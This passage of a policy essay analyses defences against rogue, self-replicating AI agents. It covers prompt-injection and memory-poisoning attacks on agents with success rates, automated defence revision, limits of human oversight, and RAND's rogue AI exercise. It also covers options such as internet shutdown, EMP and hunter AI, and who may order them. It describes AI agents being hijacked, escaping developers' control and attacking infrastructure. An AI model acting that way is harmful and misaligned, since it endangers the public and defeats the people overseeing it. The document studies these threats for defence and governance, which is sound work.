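Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on defense in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. Their system, HARD, protects an AI agent against people who try to hijack it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it will read. This differs from protecting a network, but defenders who use agents to triage alerts must do both, because a lineage could plant instructions in the data those agents read.

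HARD changes the software around the model and leaves the model itself alone. It revises a written security policy, which the model sees, and a set of rules that can block the model's proposed actions. When an attack succeeds or a task fails, a language model reads the record, decides whether the policy or the rules were at fault, and rewrites that part. After several rounds, Ruan and colleagues tested the result on tasks it had not seen:

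| Type of attack | Attacks that succeeded with no added defense | With the best handwritten defense | With HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request with fixed wording | 66.3% | 36.1% | 12.1% |
| Malicious request that the attacker keeps rewording | 36.1% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
| Malicious request split into harmless-looking steps | 30.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| False information planted in the agent's memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 13.9% |

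(The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the fixed attacks, such as 15.4 percent instead of 12.1, but HARD does best in both versions.)

HARD generalized well to new attacks of the same kinds, and less well to an attacker who adapted. It eliminated 82 percent of successful attacks with fixed wording but only 27 percent of those that the attacker kept rewording. HARD stayed fixed during that test, so the attacker could keep trying new versions against the same defense, much as an opponent can privately test malware against an installed classifier.

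Revision can also cause harm that a low attack rate conceals. When Ruan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do the rewriting, the agent still completed 95 percent of its tasks when nobody attacked it. When someone had planted false information in its memory, it completed only 7.2 percent, down from 57.8 percent before any revision. An attacker could have stopped almost all of the agent's work just by making it suspicious, much as the worms in allergy attacks could trick a filter into blocking customers.

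*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on an emulated company network. Its AI agents proposed changes such as new firewall rules, wrote the commands and corrected one another's work. The system then replayed the original attack. Of 583 defenses, 46.7 percent reduced the number of steps the attack completed and did not cut off the network, compared with 10.7 percent when a single agent did everything. Adding successful defenses one after another reduced the attack's progress by 52 percent, with no further gain after the fourth.

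A defense counted as a success if it stopped even one step, so the 46.7 percent overstates how often the defenses would have stopped an intruder. Frydman and colleagues also used a fixed attack script, excluding attackers who change their plans, and left installing the defenses on a real network to people. Their experiment is good evidence that AI can quickly produce a defense against a known attack, but it doesn't show what the attacker would do next.

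### An arms race with growing capabilities

None of these experiments followed two improving opponents for long, so predictions about that case come from theory. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race in which attacker and defender both use AI and become more capable over time.

The result depends on how long each kind of defense lasts. Detection becomes less effective as the attacker improves, so the defender has to keep rebuilding it to match the attacker's full current ability. A barrier that makes attacks harder needs strengthening only as fast as the attacker improves. If the defender removes a dangerous capability altogether, no later attacker can use it, however skilled.

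If an attacker's ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the work of detection grows in proportion, it does too. An encryption key, which is a barrier, needs only one more bit each time the attacker's guessing speed doubles, or three bits over the year. The hospital's decision never to connect its file-transfer server to radiology needs no further work as long as the separation holds.

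Nagaraj and Lee conclude that attackers keep an advantage in the rare, catastrophic cases, and that the advantage grows as AI improves. The faster AI advances, the more the defender has to rely on prevention.

The monograph's conclusion depends heavily on several assumptions. One is that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That is often true of an attacker's actions, but a company can make its own systems hold a deletion for an hour so that somebody can cancel it. Removing a capability also causes problems if people need it, and the hospital may well want to send files to radiology one day. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and have not fitted them to real attacks. Their conclusion is therefore a reason to examine which defenses lose effectiveness over time, but it does not establish how quickly that happens.

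### Three ways to keep a person involved

If each side's software responds to the other within minutes, people may have no time to judge anything. Whether that excludes people from the decisions depends on what they are supposed to decide, and when.

They can approve every action before it happens. They can supervise, so that the software acts by itself unless somebody uses a veto. Or they can set rules in advance and let the software act within them, as with the pre-authorized isolation of a computer. Suppose the software needs one minute to respond and the opponent needs 17.5 minutes to get around each response, as the agent in the Argentine medical intrusions did. The formula C/(A + C) then gives:

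| Form of oversight | Time added for people | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 30 minutes | 64% |
| Veto within five minutes | 5 minutes | 26% |
| Rules set in advance | None | 5% |

If people approved every action, the defender would be exposed only 11 percent of the time against an attacker that needs four hours. The pressure to remove people is strongest against the fastest attackers, and anything that slows an attacker reduces that pressure.

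Human reviewers would struggle to approve every command a defending agent issues. CrowdStrike estimates that attacking agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour. If a defending agent worked at that pace, a single reviewer would have 2.4 seconds per command. At 30 seconds per check, the job would take 12 or 13 reviewers. Grouping commands into one request helps, but larger requests take longer to understand. In the AI Cyber Challenge experiment, reviewers needed about 44 minutes per patch.

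Supervision with a veto takes less of people's time but relies on them to notice errors. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the system was largely automatic and its operators had been trained to trust the software. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found the same effect in a laboratory flight simulator, where people given a usually reliable automated aid missed problems it did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments contradicted it.

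These cases come from aviation and air defense, so they don't show how often a security analyst would make the same mistake, but the conditions are similar. In the hospital example, 98 percent of the alarms about large file transfers were false. An analyst who dismissed them all would be right 98 percent of the time and would miss every intrusion. More time does not always help. OpenAI's staff had no five-minute deadline on 27 June, and they still let the test continue.

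**Rules set in advance** let people make decisions at a calmer moment, but the rules then have to fit situations their writers never saw. The Cyber Grand Challenge was an extreme case. Computerworld reports that its systems applied preset policies, and the contest rules forbade anyone to correct them during play. One system followed its policy of restoring the original version of a service whenever its repair performed badly. This policy also undid repairs that worked perfectly, because an unrelated program was overloading the same computer and made them look bad. A person looking at the whole machine might have found the cause.

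### Whether setting the rules is still control

On one view, people lose little by giving up the individual decisions, because they still choose the goals, the limits and the conditions under which the software must stop. Judges, similarly, don't approve every step a police officer takes. In Frydman and colleagues' system, for example, the software added a new defense to its collection only if the attack did no better than before and the network stayed connected. Otherwise it restored the previous state. People had chosen these conditions, and the software applied them every time.

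Limits of this kind can also catch a bad revision. A simple rule that no update may push completed tasks below 50 percent would have ruled out the version of HARD that stopped nearly all work under attack. Ruan and colleagues found the problem because they had decided beforehand to measure it.

The opposing view is that such control becomes nominal, with people responsible on paper while software makes the important choices. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, point out that most existing controls were designed for AI systems that run briefly, have narrow tasks or keep a person in the loop. They expect agents that plan and learn continuously to be very hard to audit.

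Scoring rules can also fail to reward what the organizers want. Price and colleagues wanted contestants to fix the underlying flaws, so they penalized the extra memory and computing time that general-purpose protections use. They had padded the small services with useless data and calculations so that a minor change would not count as a large increase. Teams deleted the padding and used the freed memory and computing time for general-purpose protections. Contestants found this loophole even though the organizers had spent a long time looking for ways to exploit their own scoring.

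The ability to stop the software is also less useful if people are afraid to use it. If the hospital's duty manager switched off the automatic defense for an hour to find out what it was doing, an opponent that adapts in 17.5 minutes would have free access for the remaining 42 minutes or so. The manager might reasonably leave the defense running even though he no longer understood it. Separating the hospital's networks would make that hour less dangerous, so preventive barriers protect the manager's ability to intervene as well as the hospital's computers.

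Nominal control is easier to detect than to define. An organization can mix harmful proposals into those its reviewers see and count how many the reviewers reject. It can practice switching off the automatic defense. It can also check whether the software can change its own limits, and how many changes to those limits people approve each week.

If Nagaraj and Lee are right that structural barriers last longest, the most valuable decisions are also the ones people have time to think about. The hospital could let its software rewrite detection rules every few minutes but require two people to approve any connection from the file-transfer server to radiology. They would read one such request a month carefully, but probably not forty a week.

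## Who may order a machine-speed response: RAND's rogue AI exercise

A hospital can decide in advance what its own software may disconnect, but a rogue lineage also runs on other people's machines. Stopping it there requires an order from someone with authority over those machines or their owners. The research organization RAND ran an exercise in which officials and analysts faced this problem as advisers to the US president. A second RAND paper examines the most drastic orders a president could give.

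### A cyberattack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares national security decisions for the president.

The first turn began with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Someone had attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

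The players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly with other countries | Essential partner |

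The players considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. In all four runs, some players wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers faster. They also wanted to know whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on somebody's orders.

A week of uncertainty is realistic, since Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until 11 days after their first recorded action. A lineage that doubled every three days would grow fivefold in a week and almost thirteenfold in 11 days.

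The players named some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was: better protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might control, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could approve these measures in advance because they don't depend on identifying the attacker.

### What the players lacked

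In every run, the players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they were unsure which those were and doubted that the government could shut them down on a large scale. Private companies own most of them, and foreign manufacturers may have built many of the robots. Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, since a software switch might fail on a compromised machine. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

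Players lacked people who could quickly analyze a captured copy of the AI, because most of them work for AI companies. They asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need to coordinate a response. Players in the second turn also wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they did not know which would work.

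The exercise is better evidence of what informed people would ask for than of how a real crisis would go. Two thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials. In the script, the agents had spread everywhere before the players could act, which helps explain why many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. No opponent reacted to the players' choices, so the exercise did not measure the countermeasure cycle C or the adaptation time A.

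### Pulses and shutdowns

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examines three extreme measures against an AI that threatens humanity as a whole. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He leaves out local steps, such as cutting the power to a data center, although he thinks they would probably be better when defenders know where the AI is.

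Nuclear warheads detonated high above the ground produce an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. At its peak, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per meter, or 500 volts across a wire one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts that to 50 volts, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without trying it.

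One warhead would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between detonations. The pulses could cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while shielded robots might keep working. The detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met.

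Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and he considers three ways to do it:

1. The largest carriers could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks which addresses they can reach. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of these carriers are probably outside the United States.
2. The 12 operators of the root servers could switch them off. These servers are the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine operators have their headquarters in the United States and three in allied countries, which makes this the more practical option. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most names would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
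3. Workers could disconnect the main exchange points, where networks meet, and the undersea cables. Cutting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links would still carry some traffic.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organize its removal without the internet, which many of them would need to reach the infected machines.

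### AI sent after AI

Vermeer considers specialized AI tools more likely to work than the other measures, though still highly speculative. One of the two kinds he describes, "digital vermin," would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The vermin would have to keep changing to avoid removal, and a stronger AI might remove them anyway. A built-in off switch would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

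"Hunter/killer AI" would instead look for infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them. Such a tool would have to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer doubts it could do both. Limits that keep it under control could make it too weak. Its one advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from one device after another.

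Such hunters resemble the "white blood cells" that Jack Clark suggested in Import AI in response to the worm built by Guan and colleagues. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents. His brief suggestion does not cover who would release the defenders, or what they could do on a machine without its owner's consent.

Something like this happened in August 2003, when an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that used the same flaw as the Blaster worm. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was set to delete itself after a certain date. Its search for machines also flooded networks with traffic, disrupting Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy and Marine Corps network. Unlike Welchia, a language model could slow down when it detected congestion, but it would still be breaking into other people's computers, and their owners could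 not easily tell it from the attacker.

Hunters would have an average of 54 minutes to remove a copy in the fastest laboratory chain before it produced a successor. Hunters with permission to use the hosting companies' own controls would be more likely to succeed, and would do less damage, than hunters that had to break in, but someone would have to grant that permission.

### Why speed favors one authority

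A body that can see many networks may recognize an attack that looks harmless on each of them. In the simulated worm outbreak of 2004, monitors that shared the addresses they flagged collected enough samples in less than half the time. If the body can also act on systems it doesn't own, it doesn't have to negotiate with each owner, and if it has set its rules in advance, it doesn't have to meet before acting.

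Suppose a lineage occupies machines in 20 organizations, and each organization has an independent 80 percent chance of removing it within an hour. On average, 16 succeed, but the chance that all 20 do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, and a single missed copy can restart the population. If one body with the same 80 percent chance acted for all of them, it would clear every machine 80 percent of the time.

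This argument is strongest against a threat that can spread from any surviving copy. A central body has less of an advantage against an ordinary break-in, because each organization that stops one has at least protected itself. The central body would also have to be as good as the average organization at acting on networks it does not run.

### Powers that already exist

Governments hold some of these powers, but each has limits that matter here:

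| Power | Systems it covers | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency directive | Federal civilian agencies | Order any lawful protective step, including disconnection | Doesn't cover private companies |
| US grid security order | Power companies | Order measures to protect or restore the grid | The president must declare an emergency, and orders expire after 15 days unless renewed |
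| US Communications Act of 1934 | Communications networks | Close them or take control | Requires a war or threat of war |
| Japan's 2025 active cyber defense law | Servers used in attacks, including some abroad | Enter and neutralize them | An independent commission approves the action, or reviews it afterwards if time is short |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, regularly issues emergency directives. On a Sunday in December 2020, it ordered agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, a network management program that attackers had compromised, and to report back by noon the next day. In 2024 it gave agencies 48 hours to disconnect vulnerable remote-access devices made by Ivanti. A lineage as fast as the laboratory chain could make 53 hops in those 48 hours.

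The president's power over communications also might not cover an attack by an AI that belongs to nobody, because such an attack may not count as a threat of war. Officials might therefore have to identify the attacker before they knew which powers they had. The power over the grid fits better because it covers any malicious electronic act.

Japan's law comes closest to what a machine-speed defense would need. The police, and the military in the most serious cases, may break into an attacker's server and disable it. They consult the foreign minister first if the server is abroad. An independent commission oversees the government's collection of traffic data that crosses Japan's borders. Software selects technical details such as addresses and leaves out what people write to each other. Traffic that stays inside Japan is exempt, so the government could miss a lineage moving between Japanese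 machines. The law takes effect in stages up to 2027.

The exception for urgent cases could become the usual route. If the commission needed six hours to decide, a lineage with 54-minute generations would make more than six hops in the meantime, and officials could call almost every action against it urgent. The commission would then mostly review actions already taken.

### The American arrangements of autumn 2026

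President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of the vice chairs is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting.

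The charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It also proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to report incidents (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

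The force followed an accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gives the force a role in enforcing it.

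Other parts of the government focus on coordination and prosecution. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides for cooperation with AI companies and infrastructure operators on finding flaws and distributing patches. The White House (2026) describes a related program, Gold Eagle, as a way for government and industry to set priorities together. In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its own AI cases, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts doubt existing law suits such cases, because lawmakers did not write hacking and product liability rules with AI models in mind.

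These arrangements could speed up detection and patching. The published descriptions include no new power to disconnect a private company's servers or to send defending agents into its network. So RAND's players would still have no general way to order the targeted shutdowns they wanted, except in the federal government and the power grid.

### Objections to a single authority

Abuse of power is the most familiar danger. During mass protests in January 2011, Egypt's government had most of the country's internet providers withdraw their routes in less than half an hour, a national version of the first shutdown method that Vermeer describes. Service returned after five days. An authority that can shut down any server it believes is hosting a rogue AI could also shut down a newspaper's server by claiming that it hosts one, and secrecy about detection methods would make that claim hard to check.

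A central body's mistakes would also reach everyone under it at once, as in the CrowdStrike crash. Suppose each of 20 hospitals has a 1 percent chance of wrongly disconnecting itself on a given day. On average, they would lose one hospital-day every five days. A central body with the same error rate would cause the same average loss, but it would disconnect all 20 on the same day, when no neighboring hospital could take the patients.

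Attackers would have good reason to target the authority itself. Organizations used the program Orion to monitor their networks, which made it a convenient way in. In 2020, attackers hid their code in Orion updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. A lineage that gained control of a national defense system could switch off the defenders. If it controlled the communication lines, it could also forge orders from the authority.

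The authority that orders a response may still be unable to stop the defending AI it releases. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, partly so that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. That settles who may command the system, but whether an AI that rewrites its own code still obeys is a technical question. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 show that a developer can lose track of agents running on its own machines.

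Other states may object too. A defending agent's break-in to a foreign server looks like an attack, whatever its purpose, and the country concerned may not yet know about the rogue AI. If Japan and another country both sent agents to clean up the same server, each might mistake the other's agents for the enemy.

### Narrower ways to act quickly

A government could let an authority act quickly but limit what it may do and for how long. For example, the authority could isolate a machine for 72 hours but not delete anything on it, and would need an independent body's consent to extend the order. The 15-day limit on grid orders follows the same principle. Mistakes do less harm under these limits, so the authority is justified in acting on weaker evidence, as with the hospital's option of pausing a transfer. But a copy of the rogue AI that nobody removes within 72 hours resumes when the block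 ends, so the authority also needs enough people to clean the machines.

Several independent defenders would protect against both abuse and error. Suppose each of three bodies recognizes 70 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless cases:

| Who can order a block | Real attacks blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 70% | 1% |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 3% |
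| Two of the three together | 78% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree is better in both respects than relying on one, and agreement can be quick if software casts the votes. But the figures assume that the bodies make unrelated mistakes. If all three used the same AI model or the same stream of threat reports, they would tend to be wrong together, and an attacker who deceived one would probably deceive them all. Vermeer also prefers quick local and national responses, coordinated among partners beforehand, to global action by one country.

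Governments could leave operators in charge of their machines but require hosting companies and AI developers to staff an emergency contact at all hours, isolate a machine within minutes of a verified order, and maintain a control that stops a whole class of agents. OpenAI lacked such a control in July. Reporting rules alone are slower. EU law gives essential companies 24 hours to send a first warning about a significant incident, long enough for about 27 hops at the fastest laboratory rate. Requirements on providers also wouldn't bind those in countries that haven't adopted them, or the owners of hijacked household devices. RAND's players would still have wanted backups and better-protected infrastructure for those cases.

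Better protection also raises fewer worries about power than giving a single authority power over everyone's machines, which would not protect people from that authority. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that safeguards strong enough to stop a superintelligent AI would also stop a state or an AI company that used one to seize control.

Review after the fact adds almost nothing to C, and it gives officials a reason to be careful if they expect consequences. It suits actions that the authority can undo, if the victims of mistakes are compensated, but it does little for people harmed by a hospital shutdown. It also requires readable records. Since a defending agent could issue commands far faster than people can check them, reviewers would have to check a sample or rely on AI summaries, which may contain errors.

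There is therefore a good case for giving a central authority power over a short list of actions, such as isolating a machine, pausing new accounts at a hosting company, or blocking a known file. The authority could use these within minutes, because a mistake would last only hours. Someone outside the authority needs to approve each use of defensive agents that enter other people's machines, each deletion of data, and each operation abroad, even if a fast lineage gains several generations during the wait. A faster procedure for ordering an internet shutdown or a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would be worse than none, because the measure would probably fail and would certainly cause harm.
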